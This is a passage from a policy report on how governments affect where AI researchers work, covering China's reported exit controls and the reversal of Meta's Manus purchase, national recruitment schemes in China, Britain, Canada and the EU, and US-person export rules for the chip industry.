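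The order may have encouraged new labs more by affecting Anthropic's customers than by affecting its staff. Governments and companies in allied countries learned that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that this strengthens the case abroad for "AI sovereignty", the ability to build such models at home. At about the same time, a group of British companies that included the defence firm BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", though they had probably been planning it before Lutnick wrote his letter. If they train their own base model, they will add an independent lineage. Singapore's national programme has built on Alibaba's open model Qwen, which reduces the country's dependence on American companies but does not add a lineage.

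## China's limits on foreign travel by AI researchers

Some of China's AI researchers reportedly need official permission to leave the country, a rule or practice called an exit control. They can still work on their employers' best models, whereas the US order of June 2026 cut foreign researchers off from two models but did not restrict their travel. Exit controls may keep a founding team at home, but they may also discourage researchers abroad from coming back.

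### What Beijing has confirmed

Most of the evidence comes from the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. The government has published rules on exit bans and on sending technical staff abroad, but none of the press reports includes official confirmation that researchers at private AI companies need permission to travel.

| Date | Step | Basis for the claim | Official position |
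|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI founders and researchers to avoid the US | Wall Street Journal, unnamed people | No confirmation reported |
| Probably March 2025 | Some DeepSeek staff hand over their passports | Second-hand press accounts | No confirmation reported |
| March 2026 | Two founders of the start-up Manus barred from leaving | Financial Times, three unnamed people | No confirmation reported |
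| May 2026 | Some staff of private AI companies need permission to go abroad | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Ministry did not reply |
| July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Published rules | Confirmed |
| September 2026 | Some spouses and children need permission too | Bloomberg, unnamed people | Ministry did not reply |
| September 2026 | Exit bans for some breaches of export-control rules | Published regulation | Confirmed |

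The 2025 advice was not a ban. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, officials were worried about data leaks, technology theft and American companies poaching staff. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* mentions another reported fear, that the United States might detain an executive for diplomatic leverage.

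Accounts differ on when DeepSeek researchers surrendered their passports. The Next Web says the controls began "earlier this year", which would be 2026, but also dates the first case to a March shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stir. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so March 2025 fits better. The same article, citing Bloomberg, says researchers at other private companies are now surrendering passports. Bloomberg's report, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, mentions confiscated passports only for state-owned enterprises and Communist Party officials. Its sources said that researchers at private companies need permission to travel.

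Bloomberg reported in May that government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The agencies chose people based on their assessed importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, but now they needed permission. China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and state executives. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies were new.

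In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Two of the sources said that departments had already notified several people (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Bloomberg's two reports are specific and consistent, so the practice very probably exists, but they do not show how many people it affects. The Next Web describes a population growing to "several thousand researchers" but gives no source for the number.

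### What Chinese law allows

Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lets officials stop a citizen from leaving the country if they are a criminal suspect, if a court has barred them from leaving because of an unsettled civil case, or if a central government department judges that they may endanger national security or interests. The last ground does not require an offence, so it could apply to a researcher because of what they know. It is the most likely legal basis for the reported permission system, although Bloomberg's reports do not cite one.

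In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation that added a more specific ground for exit bans. Article 4, quoted in the National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, lets the commerce authorities and other departments stop a citizen from leaving the country for breaking the rules on export control or technology transfer, if the breach may endanger "industrial security or technological security". The person may get no warning before reaching the airport. The regulation sets no time limit for bans in export-control cases. The terms of six months to three years in many news accounts apply to other cases, such as people who commit crimes abroad that harm national security.

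Article 4 allows the authorities to ban someone from leaving China only if there is both a breach of the rules and a danger to security. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* therefore overstates the change when it claims that people can now be banned merely for "possessing sensitive technological or industrial knowledge". Article 4 would not require a DeepSeek engineer to get permission for a holiday in Thailand, but officials could use it to stop her from leaving if they decided that she had unlawfully explained a restricted technique to a colleague overseas.

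The National Immigration Administration defended the regulation in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The agency promised that ordinary tourism, study and business travel would continue as before, but did not address the reported permission system. A Chinese police-university professor told the newspaper that other countries have similar powers. The US State Department, for example, can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. The comparison is reasonable for Article 4 but weaker for the permission system, which applies to people nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

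The effect of the new power will depend largely on how officials use it. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" and that outsiders will learn their scope only from real cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

Another set of rules, on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, written by Oxford doctoral researcher Alexander Yen for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes a translation. The rules restrict companies from sending technical personnel abroad, organising work for them in other countries, or arranging cross-border training and technical guidance, where this involves exports that China prohibits. A company could therefore still open a sales office in Singapore, but might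 not be able to move its product engineers there.

The effect on AI companies depends on which technologies China prohibits or restricts. According to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, the Financial Times has reported that Beijing may add AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to its export-control list. The idea followed a dispute over a company that makes an AI agent.

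### How Beijing reversed the sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect, a company Xiao Hong founded in Beijing in 2022, launched the AI agent Manus in March 2025. It raised money from the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark and moved its headquarters and team to Singapore that July. Meta bought the company in December for about $2 billion.

China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus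 founders from leaving China*. Xiao and Ji faced no charges. Meta said the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law".

On 27 April an office under the NDRC publicly prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The authorities gave no specific reasons at the time, according to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to stop using the product, and that Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

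Earlier investors, including the Chinese technology group Tencent, joined Manus's managers in buying the company back at a valuation of about $2 billion, according to RTP, which cited the Financial Times. Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent was to become the largest shareholder, though with a minority stake. In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again (CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)). By October it had raised more than $500 million in a new round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

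A person familiar with the matter told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the exit limits on both founders had ended (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*). The article also says Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September, which supports the claim. If the March report was right, his travel ban lasted no more than about six months.

Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, with more than 100 employees there in December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). But all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the newspaper that the outcome was a reorganisation that tied the company more closely to Beijing.

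The intervention did not change the number of frontier labs, because Manus does not train its own large model. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Lianhe Zaobao that Manus's value lies in making existing frontier models more useful and cheaper to run. China stopped an American company from acquiring a skilled team, shifted ownership to mainly Chinese investors and probably moved some future hiring to Beijing.

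The case may still affect founders who do want to train their own models. Moving to Singapore had not put Manus out of Beijing's reach, since Xiao and Ji went back when the NDRC summoned them and the company still had affiliates in China. Singapore did not object either. China Economic Review (2026), in *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, reports that a minister, Chee Hong Tat, said a technology company's home government decides whether it may relocate. A Chinese team that wants to build a frontier lab abroad now has reason to leave before starting a company in China, and to avoid trips back.

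The order against the sale could have undone the purchase even if Xiao had been free to travel. The travel ban gave officials leverage while they reviewed the deal, and it kept the two founders, who knew the product best, from working at Meta's offices abroad. The published accounts do not show whether the company would have accepted the same terms without the ban.

### How much DeepSeek relied on experience abroad

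Travel limits could harm the Chinese labs they are meant to protect if those labs depend heavily on people who have worked overseas. The best evidence on this is Johnston and Zegart's study of DeepSeek's authors. Among those with known affiliations, about 54 per cent had worked only in China and about 30 per cent had a US affiliation at some point. The remaining 46 people, or 17 per cent, had experience in other foreign countries but not in the United States.

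The affiliations of the other 85 of the 356 authors are unknown, so these shares are uncertain. The share of the full group with purely Chinese careers would be 65 per cent if all 85 had worked only in China and 41 per cent if none had. People with no traceable record are perhaps more likely to be junior staff who have never worked abroad, which would put the true figure towards the upper end.

The method has other limits. An author list can include interns and outside collaborators, and it leaves out engineers not named on a paper. Counting affiliations treats a few months at a US university the same as a doctorate there. Career histories also cannot show who would have moved abroad if DeepSeek or the government had let them.

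DeepSeek found most of its researchers in China, so exit limits probably hurt China less than they would hurt a country that trains few specialists. But DeepSeek also benefited from earlier freedom to travel, which let some of its researchers gain experience in the US. If China had kept all its promising students at home ten years ago, DeepSeek might have started with a weaker team.

### Who needs permission and who does not

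The reported limits apply to people whom officials already consider important. They are therefore well suited to stopping an established founding team, whose members are likely to have senior jobs at well-known companies, but much less suited to stopping someone who will become important later. In 2023 the government could easily have identified Alibaba's head of research, but it would have had trouble picking out the junior engineer who would lead a training run three years later.

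The reported limits mostly don't apply to students. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, went to the United States for his doctorate before he had started a company or built a frontier model. A student today could still do the same, unless she had a parent or spouse on the list. She could later join an American lab and help found another, and her own travel would become subject to Chinese control only if she returned.

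Exit controls also cannot bring home researchers who already live abroad. Ma and Yang's figures imply that over 1,700 authors at NeurIPS 2025 alone had a Chinese first degree and worked outside China. The controls matter when one of these researchers considers a job in Beijing, or just a visit to parents there, and has to judge the chance of being unable to leave again.

Rules covering family members make that decision harder. A senior researcher may be willing to give up conferences for a well-funded post in China, but less willing to accept that a daughter would need permission to study overseas. The rules also make it harder for someone already in China to move abroad gradually by sending family first. The September change may therefore help the government keep researchers in China while making it harder to recruit them from abroad.

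The outbound investment rules cover a different group because they apply to what a company does with its staff. They could prevent a company from posting an engineer overseas to work on a prohibited technology, even if nobody considers her strategically important. If she resigned and found a job in London on her own, only the exit rules would normally matter, because her employer would not be sending her.

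### How exit limits could change the number of labs

An exit limit can add a lab in China if a team that would otherwise have joined existing labs abroad stays and starts its own company. If the team would otherwise have founded a lab in Singapore, the limit moves that lab to China and leaves the world total unchanged. If that team instead stays with its current employer because it cannot leave, the world has one fewer lab.

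The last outcome may be the most common, because most researchers who are kept from leaving will not start companies. Unlike a non-compete clause, an exit limit does not stop a researcher at Alibaba from resigning to found a rival in the same city, so it leaves more room for new labs at home than Michigan's courts left for inventors after 1985. But China's Labour Contract Law also lets employers impose non-competes on senior and technical staff for up to two years after they leave, in return for monthly pay. A government that wanted exit limits to produce more domestic labs would need to make it easier for people to change jobs at home.

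Beijing has also made foreign money harder to get. In April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun to refuse American capital unless they had clearance, The Next Web reports. A new Chinese lab may therefore keep its founders but have fewer investors to approach. Manus could replace its American backer with Chinese ones, but it already had a popular product and annual revenue of over $300 million. A team with only a plan to train a large model might find it harder to attract Chinese investors.

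The limits' effect on researchers returning to China could outweigh their other effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without limits 40 experienced researchers would leave China in a given year and 100 would return. If the limits stop 30 of the 40 from leaving but also deter 30 of the 100 from returning, China gains no researchers overall. The larger the number returning is relative to the number leaving, the smaller the share of returnees the limits would have to deter to cancel the gain.

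The sizes of the two flows are unknown, because the rising share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China includes both returnees and graduates who never left. Returnees bring know-how from foreign labs, whereas a researcher who stays at DeepSeek mostly preserves know-how that DeepSeek already has. Deterring one person like Yang could therefore cancel the benefit of keeping several good engineers.

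Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* predicts that some researchers abroad will stay there and that some in China will leave early, before officials add them to the list. Bloomberg made a similar point about engineers with global ambitions. If people leave earlier, they will gain their experience at foreign labs instead of Chinese ones, and China's effort to keep its current founders will have pushed future founders abroad. Damien Ma, who runs Carnegie's China centre, told Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, as Nusca reports. China also spends heavily on recruiting researchers from overseas, and it will have to offer them more if jobs in Beijing come with travel limits.

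Many may return anyway. A researcher who cannot get a US green card, or who fears another sudden order like the one in June 2026, may consider both countries restrictive and choose the better job. Others may expect to be too junior for the list or trust that officials will approve ordinary trips. Bloomberg reported that foreign travel requires permission. The limits will deter few people if agencies usually grant it quickly, but frequent refusals would make the rule close to a ban.

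### Signs of an effect by late 2026

The press reports give little basis for choosing between these possibilities. Bloomberg's two articles don't count applications, refusals or cancelled trips, and the predictions about return are opinions. The Manus case involved two founders during an investigation, so it is a poor guide to how officials treat a researcher who wants to attend a conference.

Some figures are weaker evidence of the travel limits' effects than they appear. The Next Web cites an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States as background to the passport policy. Most of that period came before the 2025 advice, and American visa policy, the pandemic and better jobs in China could all have contributed. Ma and Yang's figures end with a conference in December 2025, five months before Bloomberg reported the permission requirement. They might reflect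 the earlier advice against US travel, but they cannot show the effect of anything later.

Conference attendance should change first, because researchers go every year and a travel refusal takes effect at once. Paper counts would not show the change, since a researcher who cannot leave China can still be an author while a co-author presents the work. A better test would measure how in-person attendance changed after May 2026 among authors from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and compare it with the change among authors from Chinese companies whose staff are not on the list. This would be hard to carry out, because the list is secret and American visa refusals also keep Chinese researchers away from conferences in the United States.

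Any effect on researchers' return to China will take longer to appear, and any effect on the founding of labs will take even longer. Someone who accepted a post in China in early 2026 probably began planning the move before Bloomberg's report. Moonshot appeared several years after Yang finished his doctorate, and even an experienced team usually needs a year or more to train a competitive model. Any lab that these limits create or prevent is therefore unlikely to change the number of frontier labs before 2028.

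## National programmes to recruit AI researchers

Governments also compete for researchers by paying them to move or making it easier for them to enter. China has run large programmes of this kind since 2008. Britain, Canada and the European Union (EU) expanded theirs in 2025, when cuts to American research grants and then the H-1B fee gave scientists new reasons to avoid the United States.

Recruitment usually takes four steps. A government sets a budget or opens a visa, a university or company makes someone an offer, that person applies for permission to enter the country, and then they move. Ministers publicise the first step far more than the last, so most of the figures below describe plans and applications rather than people who moved.

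| Scheme | What the government announced | Offers, applications or visas | Known arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Young Thousand Talents | Money for young scientists who move full-time | Over 3,500 offers, 2011–2017 | At least 399 from the first four cohorts |
| China: K visa | Entry without an employer's invitation, from October 2025 | No count reported | No count reported |
| UK: Global Talent Fund | £54m for 60–80 people over five years | 18 recruits announced by June 2026 | Unclear; the latest ten had yet to start |
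| UK: Global Talent visa | Faster entry and some refunds | 6,655 visas in 2025, families included | Fewer than the visas, by an unknown number |
| Canada: permit for H-1B holders, 2023 | 10,000 places | About 14,200 applications and 6,100 approvals by 30 September 2023, families included | No count reported |
| Canada: Global Impact+ | C$1.7bn for about 1,000 researchers | No count reported | No count reported |
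| EU: Choose Europe | €500m in grants | No count reported | No count reported |

### China's Thousand Talents, Qiming and the K visa

The Thousand Talents Plan began in 2008 to bring leading scientists from abroad to work with Chinese institutions. Typically, a university, institute or company agreed a post with a candidate and nominated that person for an award. If officials and experts approved the nomination, the state added money to what the employer paid.

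China's Thousand Talents Plan added a branch for scientists under about 40, Young Thousand Talents, in 2010. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that the programme made offers to more than 3,500 people between 2011 and 2017, on condition that they move to China full-time. Foreigners could apply, but most recipients were Chinese-born researchers with graduate degrees from abroad.

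The senior branch also allowed part-time posts, so an award did not always mean that the recipient had moved to China. American prosecutors and funding agencies began investigating scientists who had hidden such posts from their US employers, and in 2018 China stopped publicising the plan. In August 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, a programme run by the industry ministry, had largely replaced it. Qiming offered housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), but the ministry does not publish recipients' names, so outsiders cannot count them. OpenAI granted the engineer whom prosecutors say a Saudi royal later tried to recruit $2.2 million in shares, more than three times Qiming's top bonus.

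The K visa is for people who don't yet have a job offer, so applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer. They need at least a bachelor's degree in science or technology, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *K visa launched to attract STEM talent* (2025). Once in the country, they may take part in scientific exchanges and "relevant entrepreneurial and business activities", according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals*. The Chinese government announced the visa in August 2025, a month before the US fee, so the visa was not a response to the fee, although it opened only days after it.

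The age limit and the right to work were both unclear when the visa opened. The announcement did not define "young", as Liu noted in the South China Morning Post, although related Chinese schemes stop at 40 or 45. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* says that holders may work without a sponsor, but the official wording mentions business and exchanges, not ordinary employment. A foreign engineer could therefore probably use the visa to set up a company in Shenzhen, but might need a separate permit to take a job at Alibaba.

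So far China has mostly recruited its own graduates. Nearly all the NeurIPS 2025 authors who worked in China had also earned their first degree there. The K visa had been open for only two months by then, so these data can't show whether it works, but they do show that the older schemes had attracted few foreign researchers.

### Who accepted China's offers

*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023) examined who accepted the programme's funding and how their work changed. It covered people who received offers in the first four cohorts, between 2011 and 2013, of whom 399 accepted and 73 declined.

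Scientists who declined an offer from China's Young Thousand Talents programme were already doing better than those who accepted. They published 2.93 papers a year before the offer, against 2.39 for those who accepted, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. About 89 per cent of those who declined had faculty posts abroad, compared with 14 per cent of those who accepted, and their research grants averaged $30,365 a year, compared with $4,439. Those who accepted still ranked in the top 15 per cent by output among early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames.

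China's programme appealed most to people who could run a laboratory but had not been given one. The South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists* quotes a study that found the programme attracted those with "the capability but not the funding", while top researchers preferred the West, partly because administrators there interfered less.

The 73 who declined had been more productive from the start, so to measure the effect of moving, the researchers instead matched each returnee with a scientist who had a similar education and early record but had stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27 per cent more papers than their matches, and they also published more in high-impact journals. They were last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory in these fields, on 2.4 times as many papers as their matches.

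Funding and team size explain most of that lead. With both held constant, the ratio for last-author papers fell from 2.4 to 1.4. Matching also can't account for every difference between scientists. Those who had been promised a large laboratory at a Chinese university were more likely to return, and would probably have published more anywhere with the same resources.

Returnees gained most in chemistry and the life sciences, which need expensive equipment and large teams. Training a large AI model also needs both, so an AI researcher who moved without chips and engineers would probably gain much less. The study tracked scientists through their papers, so a rise in last-author papers shows that someone became an independent academic, but not whether they started a company.

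### The UK's taskforce, fund and visa

The British government set up the Global Talent Taskforce in 2025 to find researchers, entrepreneurs and investors abroad and help them move. It reports to the prime minister and the chancellor, according to the UK government's *Leading lights of UK research spearhead search for world's best talent*. In January 2026 ministers promised to double its resources, bring in private head-hunters and create a relocation service that would start with AI researchers, as Mondaq's *New UK Immigration Measures* describes.

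The separate Global Talent Fund gives 12 universities and research institutes £4.5 million each over five years to bring in researchers, £54 million in total, according to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*. Each host chooses its own recruits and can cover all their research and relocation costs, including visas for their families. The fund aims to recruit 60 to 80 people, including research leaders and their team members, at an average of £675,000 to £900,000 per person.

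By June 2026 the hosts had recruited 18 people. The ten newest were still "set to take up" their posts, according to the UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK*. The ten include specialists in fruit-fly brains, offshore wind and eating disorders. AI appears in the descriptions of three, who work on energy systems, extended reality and quantum computing. None of the three is described as training general-purpose models.

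The Turing AI Global Fellowships come closer to what a lab's founders would need. They offer each fellow up to £5 million to move to Britain, build a team and do core AI research, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*. That is generous for an academic, but Anthropic's first announced funding round was well over ten times as large.

Most recruits enter on the Global Talent visa, which suits founders better than an H-1B because holders need no sponsor and can be employees, work for themselves or run a company. Britain issued 6,655 of these visas in 2025, about the same as the year before, and a quarter went to people from China and the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way*. Family members received 41 per cent, leaving about 3,900 for the applicants themselves,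 in all fields from physics to dance.

The UK Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review*, published in November 2026, looked at the earnings of people who received the Global Talent visa in 2022/23. Between 8 and 21 per cent of main applicants earned less than £12,571 in their second year, according to Vanessa Ganguin Immigration Law's *What MAC Review Says On Innovator Founder, Global Talent & Investor Visas* (2026). The range is wide because some applicants had no recorded earnings, and the committee could not tell whether they were in the country. The committee found that academics use the visa most and judged that the route largely works.

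The committee wants the government to abolish the Innovator Founder visa in its current form because it doubts that its holders' businesses succeed or create many jobs. Only 517 people applied for the visa in 2025. Experienced AI researchers would lose little if it were abolished, since the Global Talent visa already lets its holders start a company.

Cost has been another complaint. A five-year Global Talent visa costs one person about £5,900, mostly because of a £1,035 yearly health charge, based on the fees in Hindustan Times' *UK to expand research visa route to more than 100 companies*. In January 2026 the government said it would refund visa fees for some AI and quantum researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers*. Later that year it announced that more than 100 companies would be able to use the visa's fast track.

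These changes came after a long decline in demand for visas. City AM's *Skilled tech visa applications fall again despite AI talent push* reports that skilled technology workers made 34,936 UK visa applications in 2025, down from 53,729 in 2022. Most of that fall happened before the taskforce existed, so it doesn't show that the taskforce failed, but 18 recruits is a very small number compared with a drop of about 18,800 applications.

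### Canada's offers to H-1B holders

Two years before the H-1B fee, Canada offered work permits to H-1B holders in the United States. The Migration Policy Institute's *Canada's New Tech Talent Strategy Takes Aim at High-Skilled Immigrants* describes a three-year open work permit for up to 10,000 of them, which became available on 16 July 2023 and let holders work for almost any Canadian employer or start a business. Applications reached the limit the next day, according to the Government of Canada's *H-1B visa holder work permit*.

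Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the department had received about 14,200 applications and approved about 6,100 by the end of September. Both figures include family members, who did not count towards the cap. Approval did not commit anyone to move. An engineer in California who was waiting for a green card could keep the permit in case she lost her job. The applications show that many H-1B holders wanted another option, but they are poor evidence of how many moved to Canada.

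After the United States introduced its H-1B fee, Canada promised H-1B holders a new "accelerated pathway". In December 2025, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) still planned to launch it "in the coming months" (IRCC, *CIMM*, 2025). In February 2026, the government announced a permanent residence category that favours researchers who already have Canadian work experience (IRCC, *Canada prioritizes top talent in 2026 immigration Express Entry categories*, 2026). This helps Canada keep people more than it helps attract them. In June, the government announced a fast track for AI professionals, with work permits in as little as 20 business days. Mondaq's *Employer Options For Streamlined Immigration Paths For AI Professionals* notes that employers would still need government authorisation for each hire, and that officials had not yet said which jobs would qualify.

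The largest sum, up to C$1.7 billion, is for universities to recruit about 1,000 researchers through Canada's Global Impact+ initiative. Of this, C$1 billion pays for research chairs over 13 years, C$400 million pays for their equipment, and the rest mainly supports assistant professors, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The law firm Fragomen notes that recruits have to use existing immigration routes, mainly academic work permits. The government also doesn't intend to admit more immigrants overall, so each recruit will take a place that someone else might have had.

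### Choose Europe

The European Commission's Choose Europe scheme offers €500 million for 2025 to 2027. A scientist first finds a university or institute willing to host them, then competes for a grant with a research proposal. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, offers established scientists "super grants" of up to €7 million over seven years. A smaller pilot helps institutions hire postdoctoral researchers.

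A grant does not include a visa, which the host country has to issue. Researchers can take either kind of grant to a British university because the UK takes part in the EU's research programme, as UKRO explains. Europe's best-known new AI labs, such as Mistral, grew out of private companies and private money rather than these grants.

### Where AI researchers say they would move

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) gives some idea of how much these offers matter. It surveyed researchers about which countries they had more than a 25 per cent chance of moving to within three years. The survey went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading AI conference, and 524 of them (17 per cent) replied in the autumn of 2019.

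The United States came first, named by 58 per cent of those who lived elsewhere, followed by the UK (35 per cent), Canada (28 per cent), Switzerland (25 per cent) and France (16 per cent). China appealed mainly to people with a Chinese first degree, 53 per cent of whom named it. These answers do not amount to plans to move. About 63 per cent of the US residents did not rule out leaving, yet the large majority of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed at US institutions.

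Respondents could choose several reasons for a move:

| Factor in a decision to move | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives in the new country | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The last figure is low partly because many respondents were citizens of the country where they lived. Among US residents who had earned their first degree in another country, 40 per cent named immigration difficulties.

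In response to another question, 69 per cent of US residents considered visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research in the country, compared with 44 per cent in the UK and 29 per cent in Canada. The share was between 10 and 18 per cent in China and three European countries, though only 21 respondents lived in China. The US figure includes Americans who had watched colleagues struggle, so it does not show how many respondents had trouble with their own visas.

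Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a CSET survey of AI graduates with American doctorates, in which those who had left the United States gave similar reasons. They most often named job opportunities (58 per cent) and family and friends (57 per cent), while one third named the US immigration system. A cheaper or faster visa may therefore sway someone choosing between two good jobs, but it rarely makes up for a worse job.

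The survey predates ChatGPT, the 2025 fee and the fivefold or larger pay rises that some AI researchers have received since. In a *Nature* poll published in March 2025, about three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 US scientists who responded said they were considering leaving the country, often for Europe or Canada. The poll covered all of science, and people who wanted to leave had more reason to answer, so it cannot be used to update the 2019 figures for AI.

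### Two researchers who joined Chinese companies

Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google, where he helped build its neural translation system and became a vice-president at Google DeepMind. In early 2025 he moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead basic research at Seed, the division that trains its AI models. The Young Thousand Talents programme had struggled to attract established researchers like him.

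Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Princeton, and worked on AI agents at OpenAI. Press reports in September 2025 linked him to Tencent and mentioned pay of up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million), which Tencent dismissed as a rumour. That December the company made him its chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its language-model team.

Neither man is known to have moved under a state programme. Qiming is secretive, so an award can't be ruled out, but it would probably have mattered little given the size of the sums. Even a quarter of the amount Tencent is rumoured to have paid would be five times Qiming's largest reported signing bonus. Both men also got senior roles at companies with money, chips and hundreds of engineers, which a state scheme can't easily provide. Because the pay and responsibility came together, it is hard to say which mattered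 more.

Researchers who are frustrated with an American lab do not always move to China. A different Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that his disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China was a large part of the reason.

### Whether recruits found new labs

Most recruits strengthen existing organisations. ByteDance and Tencent were both training their own models before Wu and Yao arrived, so the two moves strengthened those labs' staff, and perhaps sped up their work, but did not increase the number of labs. The British fund and Canada's new chairs both place recruits in universities and research institutes. No founder of the eight labs compared earlier is known to have changed country through a state talent programme.

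Academic recruits may still lead to new labs through their students. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987 with support from a Canadian research institute. One of his doctoral students there, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence. If Hinton had stayed in Pittsburgh, Sutskever might have studied something else. However, OpenAI opened in San Francisco, not Canada, and only in 2015, 28 years after Hinton's move.

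A government that wanted a lab sooner would have to recruit a team. Britain's fund instead gives 12 hosts equal shares to spend on individuals in different fields. Meta and DeepMind did more to bring such a team together by opening research offices in Paris, although neither meant to create a competitor.

The host country would also have to let recruits leave the jobs they came for. A researcher on Canada's 2023 open work permit could have resigned from a Toronto bank and started an AI company the next day. The 2026 fast track begins with an employer's application, and such permits normally tie the worker to that employer, so an engineer who used it to join an existing lab would need a new permit before leaving to found her own.

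## Rules against working for a rival's chip industry

A state can also forbid its own people to do certain work for a foreign rival. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea all have such rules for the chip industry, and use them mainly against Chinese companies. Most of these rules let engineers travel but restrict what they may do or take with them, unlike China's reported travel limits, which keep researchers in the country.

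### The US-person rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required "U.S. persons" to get a licence for specific activities that support the development or production of certain chips in China.

Export controls usually apply to products, but this one applies to people, even if the product has no link to the United States. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) called it potentially one of the most far-reaching changes in the package. For example, an American engineer who installed a Japanese machine in Wuhan could now break US export law because of her citizenship, even if that law didn't cover the machine.

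US persons include citizens, green-card holders, protected refugees and asylees, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa in California is therefore a "foreign person" when his employer shows him controlled technology and a "US person" when he supports a Chinese chip factory. If he moves back to Shanghai, he stops being a US person, but an American colleague who moves with him remains one.

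The rule mainly covers advanced chips. In 2022 that meant processors at about the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a newer process), and memory chips above set densities. The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, requires people to have a licence if they authorise or carry out deliveries to factories that make such chips, or service equipment there. For some kinds of chipmaking machine, the rule applies whatever the factory makes. Clerical work does not need a licence, nor does sharing published information or the results of fundamental research.

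An American who repairs etching machines at an advanced Chinese factory needs a licence, but one who runs the company's payroll does not. Asia Times therefore overstated the rule when it reported a ban on US persons working for Chinese semiconductor firms. It is less clear whether an American who only advises on improving a manufacturing process needs a licence, because advice is neither a delivery nor a repair.

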